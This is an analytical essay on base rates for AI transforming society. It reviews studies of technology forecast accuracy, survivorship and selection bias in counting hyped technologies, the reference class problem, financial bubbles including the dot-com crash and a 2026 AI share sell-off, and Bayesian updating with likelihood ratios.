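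Nobody has published a full count for the later lists. *techno-optimism and the flop* (Duarte and Zhang, 2025) discusses the 240 technologies that the magazine had chosen by then. The flops it describes include phones with 3D interfaces (2010), nanomaterials to close wounds instantly (2007) and cars that communicate with one another (2015). Other cases are hard to score, such as Project Loon, Google's plan to provide internet access from balloons. The magazine chose Loon in 2015 and Google closed it in 2021, but the goal was sound, and Starlink's satellites now provide that access. Duarte and Zhang want the magazine to name a goal for each choice and to score its own record.

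### Scored forecasts

Other researchers have scored individual predictions about technology, some of them covering several decades.

The best-known study concerns the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in *The Year 2000*. Krugman thought that about a third had happened. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, instead had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% met that standard. The judges gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

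Krugman's figure of one third and Albright's of 45% differ because different people judged the same list of predictions. The panel's members also disagreed widely about how many predictions had come true. Some predictions were too vague to judge, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit.

Muehlhauser also asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the predictions. They called a separate list of 25 less likely innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. They must therefore have given each of the 100 likelier innovations more than an 83% chance. If so, they expected about twice as many successes as they got. Muehlhauser warns that it is hard to know how difficult the predictions were because nobody asked other experts at the time.

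Albright's most useful result for AI is that about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, while each of the other eight fields scored below 50%. This matches Funk's list and the pattern Krugman noticed. But it is hard to apply to AI, because most of the AI pioneers' failed forecasts were also about computing. The computing and communication predictions that came true were largely about computers and networks becoming cheaper and more widespread.

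Older forecasts did about as well as Kahn and Wiener's. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Three of his other findings bear on how far to trust experts and sceptics:

- Technical expertise helped only a little, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all.
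- People who predicted that things would stay the same were neither more nor less accurate than people who predicted change.
- Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

The last finding matters most here because the claim that AI will transform society is about effects. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a machine will exist may still be wrong about what people will do with it. The finding applies equally to sceptics who predict small effects.

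In his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, marketing professor Steven Schnaars reviewed forecasts of market growth made in the 1960s and 1970s and found that more than half had failed. He thought forecasters had been so impressed by the technology that they neglected to ask whether customers would want it at the price.

Military forecasts have done much better. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti scored predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, including drones, guns, missiles and electronic warfare. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

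One likely reason for the high score is that armed forces pay for the equipment their planners expect. Kott writes in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. A forecaster in the 1990s could therefore see much of the equipment of 2020 already in laboratories and budgets. Commercial technologies have no guaranteed buyer, so the 76% is a poor guide to them. It also measures only whether the equipment appeared, not whether it changed warfare or society.

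Forecasters who grade their own predictions also report high scores. Dan Luu, a programmer who has examined futurists' records, quotes a claim that Ray Kurzweil's predictions were 86% accurate, with 115 of 147 correct and another 12 off by only a year or two. On his blog Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines puts his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%. These figures don't belong in a base rate, because futurists choose which of their predictions to count and how generously to read them.

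### A direct estimate

In the paper on reference classes for AI risk, Freitas-Groff comes closest to answering this question by estimating how often inventions transform the world "on par with the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing". That is a much stricter test than a change in how most people live or work.

He started with an online timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could tell a story about how they would fundamentally change the world. He grouped these into categories to avoid counting an invention and its replacement separately, then judged which had actually transformed the world. He calculated a separate rate for historic inventions in general.

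To turn the counts into probabilities, he used a distribution called Beta(0.5, 0.5) as his prior. It describes a forecaster's beliefs about an unknown success rate *p* before seeing any cases, and its density is proportional to

1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

The curve is lowest at 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%, so it gives extra weight to the possibility that nearly all inventions succeed or nearly all fail. After *k* successes in *n* cases, the distribution becomes Beta(*k* + 0.5, *n* − *k* + 0.5). Its mean, which serves as the probability that the next case will succeed, is

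(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

In effect, the forecaster adds half a success and half a failure to the record. Laplace's rule, used in the earlier calculation about AI winters, adds one of each. The choice makes little difference once there are twenty cases.

| Record | Simple share | With Beta(0.5, 0.5) | With Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 20 | 0% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 successes in 20 | 10% | 11.9% | 13.6% |
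| 5 successes in 20 | 25% | 26.2% | 27.3% |

Counting three more of the twenty inventions as transformative more than doubles the estimate, from 11.9% to 26.2%. The estimate therefore depends far more on judgements about history than on the choice of prior. The sample is also so small that, with two successes in twenty, the formula's 95% range for the true rate runs from about 2% to 28%.

Freitas-Groff estimates that 17.8% of potentially transformative inventions transform society within fifty years, compared with 1.25% of historic inventions in general. He also calculated how high the true rates could be before a record like the one he found would have less than a 1% chance of occurring. These limits were 53.7% for potentially transformative inventions and 5.1% for the general group, so his data do not rule out that nearly half of the inventions that look transformative really are.

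He combines the two rates into a weighted average of 13.7%, which implies that he gives the potentially transformative group three times as much weight. The average is hard to interpret because the two rates are shares of different things. If an invention is already known to be promising, there is no need to average its odds with the odds for inventions in general. Powerful AI clearly looks potentially transformative, so 17.8% is the relevant figure.

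That figure is rough. His estimate for transformation within ten years is 19.5%, higher than his estimate for fifty. Anything that happens within ten years also happens within fifty, so the two estimates must be based on somewhat different sets of inventions. He also already knew how the inventions had turned out when he judged which ones would have looked transformative beforehand. He expects the rate to be about right for superhuman AI, or perhaps a bit low.

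### What each number is a share of

| Source | Share of what | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | Technologies on Gartner's charts | Completing the whole cycle | About 20% |
| The Economist | Technologies that fell into the trough | Recovering from it | About 40% |
| Funk | 33 scorable "breakthroughs", 2001–2005 | More than $10 billion in sales by about 2015 | 12% |
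| Krugman | 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely | Happening by 1998 | About 33% |
| Albright | The same 100 innovations | Happening by 2000, in the judgement of a panel | About 45% |
| Albright | Those in computers and communication | The same | About 80% |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Coming true, or being on the way | Under 50% |
| Schnaars | Business forecasts of growing markets, 1960s and 1970s | Coming true | Under 50% |
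| Kott and Perconti | 1990s forecasts of military technology | Coming true by 2020 | 76% or more |
| Freitas-Groff | Potentially transformative inventions | Changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution | 17.8% |
| Freitas-Groff | Historic inventions in general | The same | 1.25% |

A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a heralded technology will exist and work roughly as described is 33–50%, and higher for computing. The chance that it will have $10 billion in sales within about fifteen years is about 10–15%, or perhaps 40% if it is mainly software and data. For a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, the best single figure is 17.8%, but the evidence is compatible with anything from a few per cent to about half.

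None of these studies measured the chance that a heralded technology will change how most people live or work. Of Funk's four successes, only data mining has plausibly done so, through the advertising and recommendations that most internet users see every day. Counting that as one success in 33 gives 4.4% by the Beta formula. Freitas-Groff's 17.8% comes from a stricter test, but he chose his inventions from a timeline of ones that people remember, which probably raises the rate. A range of about 5% to 20% is therefore defensible, and the fact that AI is a computing technology is a reason to prefer the upper half.

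The second step of the sceptics' argument, that most heralded technologies did not transform society, holds across that whole range. Its implications for AI depend on what other evidence they consider. Evidence that is nine times as likely for a transformative technology as for a disappointing one would raise a 5% prior probability of transformation to about 32%, and a 20% prior to about 69%.

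## How do survivorship and selection distort the count?

The 5% to 20% range for heralded technologies comes from compiled lists, and the choice of what to include can change the result a great deal. Suppose, for example, that prominent people heralded 40 technologies. Eight transformed society, 24 did not, and eight are too recent to score. The success rate so far is 20%.

### Forgotten failures and famous flops

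Survivorship bias comes from counting only the cases that still exist or that people still remember. In the textbook example, which *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) repeats, engineers who inspect returning planes see only the damage that a plane can survive.

Two people can recall only real cases from the 40 technologies and still get different success rates. An enthusiast will probably remember all eight successes, because people still use them, but perhaps only six failures, which gives 8 out of 14, or 57%. A sceptic who has read many articles about flops might recall two successes and 12 failures, which gives 2 out of 14, or 14%.

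The same formula describes both errors:

remembered odds = true odds × (share of successes remembered ÷ share of failures remembered)

Excluding the undecided cases, there are 8 successes and 24 failures, so the true odds of success are 1 to 3. The enthusiast remembers every success but only a quarter of the failures, and so gets odds of 4 to 3, which is four times too high. The sceptic remembers a quarter of the successes and half the failures, and so gets odds of 1 to 6, which is half the true figure. Forgetting cases doesn't bias the estimate if successes and failures are forgotten at the same rate. Someone who recalls two successes and six failures still gets the correct success rate of 25%.

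These errors carry over into forecasts about AI. Given the nine-to-one evidence used in earlier illustrations, a forecast that starts from the true rate of 25% would rise to 75%, while the enthusiast's would rise to 92% and the sceptic's to 60%.

Mutual funds that do badly often close and drop out of the records, and economists have measured the resulting survivorship bias. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026), a paper on Indian shares, reviews this work. Elton, Gruber and Blake found in 1996 that counting only surviving funds overstated returns by 1.4% a year, which would make an investment look about 30% larger after twenty years. They also found that the bias grows with the length of the period studied. It probably grows with time for technologies too, since few people can name the failed inventions of the 1920s.

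Survivorship bias can also create patterns that aren't there. Carhart found in 1997 that successful funds' apparent tendency to keep doing well largely disappeared once he corrected for it. Michael Mullany, who reviewed Gartner's charts and found few technologies that followed the hype cycle, suspects a similar bias in how people see the cycle. Gerard quotes him explaining that people remember successful technologies more easily because "we're surrounded by them". If people mostly remember the technologies that recovered from a slump, recovery will seem normal.

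Lists of famous flops, such as Eden's, have the opposite bias because they include only disappointments. The flops are also unusual failures. People remember the Segway because of its famous backers, which most failed products lacked.

### Successes that people stop counting

Some successes become so ordinary that people stop thinking of them as technology. People asked to name technologies that changed daily life are more likely to mention smartphones than refrigerators or lifts. If someone counting overlooks three of the eight successes for this reason, the success rate falls from 8 out of 40 (20%) to 5 out of 37 (14%).

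The same distortion affects AI's own record. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* points out that people long considered chess the pinnacle of intelligence, but stopped thinking of chess programs as intelligent after one beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If achievements no longer count as AI successes once they become routine, AI will seem to have mostly failed.

Other technologies succeed under a new name, as parts of nanotechnology did. AT&T showed its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, at the 1964 World's Fair and began selling the service in 1970, but it attracted few customers. Someone who looks for the Picturephone today will record a failure, even though video calls are now common. *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of Mullany's findings, notes that some technologies make progress when nobody is looking, so an early flop can keep its bad reputation long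 after the idea has worked.

If two of the 24 failures in the example kept their original promise under a new name, the success rate rises from 20% to 25%.

### Cases too young to score

The eight undecided technologies affect the result more than any of the small corrections above. The table compares four ways to treat them.

| Treatment of the undecided cases | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
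| Count them as failures | 8 ÷ 40 | 20% |
| Leave them out | 8 ÷ 32 | 25% |
| Use survival analysis | 1 − (37/40 × 24/29) | 23% |
| Count them as successes | 16 ÷ 40 | 40% |

Leaving out technologies whose outcomes are still undecided usually biases the count. A technology can succeed at any time, but nobody can fairly call it a failure until its deadline has passed, so the settled cases among recent technologies will include too many successes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* found a bias of this kind in data from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events.

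Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for cases that have not finished, such as patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. It uses the fact that each undecided technology has already gone some years without succeeding. Suppose that three of the eight successes came within 15 years of the heralding and five came later, and that all the undecided technologies are 15 years old. The calculation then has three steps:

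1. All 40 technologies had 15 years in which to succeed, and 37 did not.
2. Of those 37, only the 29 older ones have had more time, and 24 of them still did not succeed.
3. The chance of not succeeding is 37/40 × 24/29, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of success.

This assumes that the young technologies will do as well as the older ones did. That may be wrong if most of the young ones are in computing and most of the older ones are in energy or transport.

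### Hindsight and double counting

People who know how a technology turned out find it hard to judge it as they would have at the time, and this affects which technologies they include. A historian who knows that the internet succeeded will look for early predictions about it and find plenty, but few people search old newspapers for predictions about a product they have never heard of. Omitting forgotten products raises the apparent success rate, while defining "hype" as a promise that failed lowers it by excluding successes.

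Hindsight also affects where people draw the line between success and failure. Suppose that three of the 24 failures are near misses, widely used but not life-changing, and that three of the eight successes only just qualify. An enthusiast who counts the near misses as successes gets 11 out of 40 (27.5%), while a sceptic who counts the marginal successes as failures gets 5 out of 40 (12.5%), even though they agree on every fact about the technologies.

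Counting variants separately can raise or lower the success rate. If a counter splits the internet into email, the web, online shopping, social media and streaming, one success becomes five and the rate rises to 12 out of 44, or 27%. Splitting virtual reality into five headsets turns one failure into five and lowers the rate to 8 out of 44, or 18%. Splitting also makes the sample look larger than it is, because the five headsets failed for many of the same reasons.

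### Rules for a sound class

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by following five rules, and the order matters:

1. **Fix the list from sources of the time.** Take every entry in a document written before the outcomes were known, such as Gartner's 1995 chart, including the entries that nobody now recognises.
2. **State the threshold beforehand.** Write down what will count as success, and by what date, before looking up any results.
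3. **Score blind.** Ask one person to describe what became of each technology without its name or publicity, and ask several others to score the descriptions separately.
4. **Report the undecided cases.** Give their number, and the success rate if all of them fail and if all of them succeed.
5. **Try several definitions.** Publish the result for each one, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.

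Blind scoring never works perfectly, because scorers will recognize the internet from any description. Using several independent scorers still helps, since their disagreements show which cases are doubtful. A list made at the time also has its own biases, such as *Technology Review*'s leaning towards university research.

Of the published counts, Albright's comes closest to these rules, while Freitas-Groff's, which draws on a modern timeline, breaks the first.

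### Two samples of sudden jumps

Two studies of a related question show how much the choice of sample matters. Both examined how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its past trend, because such a leap in AI could leave people little time to react. A sudden leap is different from a transformation of society, so neither study gives a base rate for the sceptics' argument.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy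 released per weight of explosive.

One study found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it examined, or 32%. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and had offered a bounty for suggestions, so they warned that 32% was at best an upper limit for trends in general.

Double counting also affected the result. The 38 trends covered only about 21 areas, and four of the trends measured the height of buildings and other structures in slightly different ways. The ten events behind the large, robust jumps, described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), fall in nine of the 21 areas, so counting by area instead of by trend raises the rate from 32% to 43%.

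The choice of trend line mattered even more in some cases. The *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time when measured against steady growth in ship size. Grace notes that the growth of British warships had been accelerating, and on a curve that fits this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

One reader objected that measuring jumps in years ahead of trend hides recent ones, because a technology has to improve enormously to get a century ahead when progress is fast. AI Impacts did not count AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, as ten years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered only two years of earlier results. AlexNet still changed the direction of AI research, so a record of sudden jumps can miss important events.

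Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had contributed to AI Impacts' research, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology to avoid choosing them for their jumps. They ranged from aviation and radar to furniture and roller coasters. He judged that 19 had a sudden jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in 50, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

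Sempere worked quickly, mostly from the Wikipedia articles, and he suspected that his interest in sudden jumps made him see too many. Critics raised other problems:

- An AI Impacts researcher found that the two studies shared seven of the technologies with supposedly big jumps, and that AI Impacts had confirmed only three of them. That is close to Sempere's guess of a third.
- The same researcher pointed out that a broad category such as robotics has more chances to contain a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere checked, and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories.
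- Another critic disputed individual cases. For example, the type of transistor that Sempere had in mind did not change how fast the cost of computing was falling.
- The same critic argued that a jump at some point in a field's history is much more likely than a jump at one particular moment, such as when AI reaches human level.

Sempere published his data and reasoning, so his critics could check each judgement. One noticed that the totals in an early version added up to 60 technologies instead of 50.

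### One case, many classes

Even a perfect count of the 40 technologies would not settle whether they are the right class for AI. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn observed in the nineteenth century that each thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, repeat an example about a rodeo where 99% of the crowd did not pay to enter. The share was 10% among the Boy Scouts and a third among the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there, so there are no others to compare him with. The chance that he did not pay could be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which group is used.

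Like Alfred, AI gets different odds from different reference classes. The record of heralded technologies gives it a 5–20% chance of transforming society, while Laplace's rule applied to AI's two earlier booms gives about 25%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but often no single class is the narrowest. For example, computing technologies and heavily funded technologies overlap, but neither class contains the other. The class that fits AI best contains only AI, and its outcome is unknown.

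In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. In his view, every probability is relative to some condition. The chance that AI will transform society given that it is a heralded technology and the chance given that it is a computing technology are different quantities, so they don't conflict. But a forecaster who needs a single number still has to choose a condition, and there is no general rule for choosing one.

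Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when forecasters make many predictions, because their disagreements can be tested. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the 40 technologies a 20% chance of success. Another gives 50% to the ten that involve computing and 10% to the other thirty. Both expect eight successes in total. If five of the ten computing technologies succeed, the first forecaster's figure was much too low for that group, which gives forecasters a reason to treat computing separately. But such tests can't settle the probability for AI, because a forecaster can keep adding features, such as two earlier winters or a billion users, until AI is the only technology left in the class.

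## Does a financial bubble show that a technology will disappoint?

People who call AI a bubble may mean that investors will lose money or that the technology will disappoint, and either can happen without the other. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) reports that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, expects that AI will transform the economy and that many investors will lose money. Storm made both claims in one paper, arguing that generative AI had peaked and that the bubble was about to burst.

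### What makes a price rise a bubble

Economists usually say that a share is overpriced if it costs more than the company's future profits justify. But nobody knows future profits, so investors who paid a price that later collapsed may have made a reasonable bet. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore call any steep rise and fall in prices a boom and bust episode. They call it a bubble only if many inexperienced investors joined in or investors relied on particularly foolish arguments.

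Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio company of the 1920s, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Even counting dividends, the price did not recover until the 1960s. But radio kept spreading through the slump, from about 40% of American households in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940.

Pastor and Veronesi (2006), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show that prices can rise and collapse like this even if every investor is rational. In their model, a new technology starts out small, so investors can limit their risk by owning many other things. As the technology spreads, its success or failure begins to affect the whole economy. Investors can no longer avoid the risk, so they will pay less for the shares. Share prices can therefore fall because a technology is succeeding. Pastor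 and Veronesi found support for the model in American railways from 1830 to 1861 and in the internet from 1992 to 2005. Both technologies succeeded, so these cases do not show how the shares of disappointing technologies behave.

### Where bubbles form

Most research on bubbles looks only at famous ones. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying the diets of champion racehorses without checking what the losers ate. They instead studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not a bubble formed, and then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones, including the internet and liquid crystal displays. They found four factors that make a bubble more likely:

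1. **Uncertainty** about who will profit. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from selling sets, making broadcasts or building transmitters.
2. **Pure-play companies**, whose fortunes depend on the new technology and whose shares the public can buy.
3. **Shared narratives** that persuade many investors at once. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public for the first time.
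4. **Novice investors**, who are less able to judge whether a price makes sense.

Electric lighting shows how much bubbles depend on the market for shares. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. His backers were mostly wealthy local businessmen who meant to keep their shares, and hardly anyone traded them. Around forty dubious lighting companies also tried to raise money in the city, but there is little evidence that they got much.

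In London, a company with the rights to Brush's system set up smaller companies to light particular areas. The London Stock Exchange accepted small companies that New York would have refused, and it gave buyers up to two weeks to pay, so people could speculate with money they did not have. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the main Brush company lost £600,000 in market value in three days of trading. Investors in both cities were betting on the same lamps, so the London bubble did not show a flaw in them.

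### How often bubbles and crashes happen

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues used statistical tests to look for bubbles in the shares of companies that launched 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000, and found them in 73% of cases. Bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it made other products more useful, as smartphones did for apps. The companies typically sold new shares during the bubble. Their shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, so early investors who held on through the crash still did well on average.

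*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2016) examined whether a sharp rise in share prices predicts a crash. It found 41 occasions since 1928 when the shares of an American industry at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 22 of them, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years. The risk of a crash increased with the size of the rise.

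| Rise over two years, beyond the market's own | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 100% | 54% |
| 150% | 81% |

Investors who bought an industry's shares after a sharp rise still earned about as much as the market on average, because some industries never crashed and the others usually kept rising before they did. Health companies' shares more than doubled in the two years to April 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years. The economist Robert Shiller called American shares a bubble in December 1996. Prices then doubled, and even at their 2003 low they were higher than when he gave the warning.

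Sales growth during the rise did not help predict which industries would crash. Crashes were more likely if prices had swung sharply, companies had sold many new shares, or newer firms had gained the most. Sales growth is the measure closest to customer demand, so this suggests that a crash reveals little about the product. The evidence is thin, though, because several of the 41 cases belong to the same boom, such as the four that were parts of the dot-com bubble.

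### Why the studies cannot be read backwards

The 73% figure is the share of important innovations that had bubbles. If AI is in a bubble, the figure that matters is the share of technologies with bubbles that turned out to be important. Neither Sorescu and colleagues nor Goldfarb and Kirsch can estimate that share, because they studied only important innovations.

Suppose 20 of 100 new technologies become important. These numbers are invented, but the first row has about the same bubble rate as the real sample.

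| | Bubble | No bubble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Important** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Unimportant** | 20 | 60 | 80 |

75% of the important technologies had bubbles, but only 15 of the 35 technologies with bubbles, or 43%, became important. Of the technologies without bubbles, only 8% became important, so in this example a bubble is a good sign.

The result depends on how many unimportant technologies had bubbles, which the studies leave out. If 60 of them did, the bubble rate would be 75% for important and unimportant technologies alike, and a technology with a bubble would have the same 20% chance of being important as any other. If 72 of them did, that chance would drop to 17%, and a bubble would be a slightly bad sign.

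Nobody has counted the cases in the table's second row. If bubbles follow publicity, as Sorescu and colleagues found for major innovations, most unimportant technologies will have none, because few people hear of them. But heralded technologies get publicity even if they later disappoint. Shares in 3D Systems, a maker of 3D printers, lost more than 90% of their value between early 2014 and early 2016, and 3D printing remains a niche business. Among heralded technologies, the two rates are probably closer together than in the table, so a bubble is weak evidence either way about whether a technology will disappoint.

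### The dot-com crash

The internet is the clearest case of a technology that spread while its investors lost fortunes. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, stood at 1,005 when the browser company Netscape went public in August 1995. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002, a 77% loss that wiped out $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until January 2018.

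The online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion in February 2000, more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us, which sold as much in a day as eToys had sold in all of 1999. Shares in eToys fell from $86 to 9 cents, and it shut down in March 2001. Investors were right that people would buy toys online, but wrong about how soon shops would profit from it and which ones would.

Americans kept going online through the dot-com crash, and online retail sales in the United States roughly tripled between 2000 and 2005. Croucher (2026) notes in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the companies that had laid too much cable went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up with the networks they left behind.

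AI's defenders sometimes answer that today's leading companies, unlike eToys, make large profits. Mind Matters (2024) objects that most of the money in the dot-com bubble was in big, established companies such as Cisco, Intel and Dell. Cisco made the equipment that carried internet traffic and stayed in business, but its share price did not pass its 2000 peak until December 2025. Shares in a profitable company that supplies a successful technology can still be a bad investment.

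### AI on the bubble scale

In October 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant, writing for Wired, asked Goldfarb to score AI on the four factors, and Goldfarb gave it 8 out of 8. Nobody knew whether chipmakers, data-centre owners or AI developers would keep the profits, small investors could buy shares in companies that depended on AI, and the story was easy to tell. The closest matches among past technologies were aviation and broadcast radio, whose shares helped inflate the bubble that burst in 1929. The score is a good reason to expect investors to lose money, but not to expect AI to disappoint, since radio soon reached most American homes and aircraft later replaced ocean liners.

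Floridi, in *Why the AI Hype is another Tech Bubble* (2024), compares AI with five earlier bubbles, including the dot-com, telecom and cryptocurrency booms. He finds shared features such as a potentially disruptive technology, many small investors, weak regulation and new ways of valuing companies. PPC Land reports that investors were looking at the size and test scores of AI models instead of profits, much as dot-com investors had counted website visitors.

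Floridi compares AI only with bubbles, so he cannot tell how many technologies had the same features without a bubble. His list includes the internet, so it does not show that AI will fail, and he does not claim that it will. DirectIndustry (2024) quotes his comparison with electricity, which took about 30 years to change industry.

Some analysts disagreed that AI was in a bubble. *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025) describes five gauges that the analyst Azeem Azhar uses to tell a boom from a bubble. In November 2025, only the gauge comparing AI revenue with investment was in the danger zone, with revenue covering about a sixth of the spending. Azhar calls a rise in prices a boom if profits eventually catch up, which nobody can know until later.

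Since then, AI companies have borrowed far more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, Nvidia invests in a company that uses the money to buy Nvidia's chips, which makes it hard to tell how much demand is independent. According to Bank figures reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies more than doubled their AI-related bond sales in 2026, to over $305 billion. Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. If investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, these companies could struggle to meet their commitments, and the trouble could spread to other lenders.

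The Bank's warning is about debt, and the same report describes AI's abilities, especially those of AI agents, as still growing. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also separates financial risk from the technology's prospects. It accepts that AI may bring large productivity gains, but warns that share prices depend on very ambitious profit forecasts.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

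AI shares have since fallen sharply. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October and was nearly 12% below it by 5 November. Two weeks later it fell 10% in one week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. Prices partly recovered in late November, then fell again on 4 December.

A fall in share prices is evidence about AI only if news about AI caused it, and investors were reacting to several things at once. The drop on 5 November followed election gains by the Democrats, which raised fears of stricter rules for AI and data centres. Two weeks later, investors were worried about high interest rates, the price of Anthropic's newly listed shares and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's shares fell 23% that week, although the company had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than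 doubled in a year.

The news on 4 December had more to do with demand. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. Customers had responded coolly to its latest model, GPT-6.2. This is evidence against the most optimistic forecasts, but OpenAI's revenue was still about twice what it had been in March. We can't tell from a two-month pause whether the market is nearly full or customers are moving to competitors.

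### Could a crash delay AI?

A crash can slow down even a sound technology. After the 1882 bubble in London, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that discouraged investment in electric lighting. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that London stayed dark well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York were lit, and that British engineers lost years of experience. Croucher warns that a long slump in AI shares could similarly deprive promising start-ups of funding along with speculative ones.

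AI may be more exposed to this danger than the internet was. By 2000, people could get online through existing telephone lines and paid for their own access. AI developers, by contrast, depend on investors to pay for training each new model. The ECB found that most of the big American cloud companies now spend more cash than they bring in, so those companies also rely on lenders.

The equipment would also lose value faster. Cable laid in the 1990s was still useful decades later, but a data centre's chips can become uneconomic within a few years as better ones appear. How quickly this happens is disputed. Nolan reports that in 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused cloud companies of overstating how long their chips will last, which he said would inflate the industry's profits by $176 billion over three years.

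Other considerations suggest a shorter delay. Existing models would keep working after a crash, and nobody can withdraw open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Bankrupt companies would sell their chips and buildings cheaply. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), Doctorow calls the dot-com bubble terrible but describes how, in the San Francisco area after it burst, rents fell, servers became cheap, and skilled programmers began building things because people needed them. He thinks it can be hard to tell before a bubble bursts whether it will leave anything useful behind.

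A crash would therefore matter most to near-term forecasts. A three-year funding shortage could undermine a forecast that AI will transform work by 2030, but it would hardly change a forecast for 2050. Electric lighting arrived in London at least a decade late and still replaced gas.

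## Does AI at the end of 2026 still look like a member of the class?

Judging by the published counts, about 5% to 20% of heralded technologies change how most people live or work. A forecaster who starts from that range must then adjust it for the evidence about AI itself. How far to adjust depends on how much better that evidence fits a transformative technology than a disappointing one.

### From a base rate to one case

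The likelihood ratio measures this. It compares how common a piece of evidence is in two groups:

likelihood ratio = share of transformative technologies with the evidence ÷ share of disappointing technologies with it

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 60% of transformative technologies were improving quickly four years into their boom, compared with 20% of disappointing ones. The likelihood ratio would be 3, which would raise a prior of 12% (odds of 12 to 88) to about 29% (36 to 88). If only 6% of disappointing technologies had improved that quickly, the ratio would be 10 and the posterior about 58% (120 to 88).

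| Prior | Posterior with a ratio of 3 | Posterior with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 12% | 29% | 58% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% |

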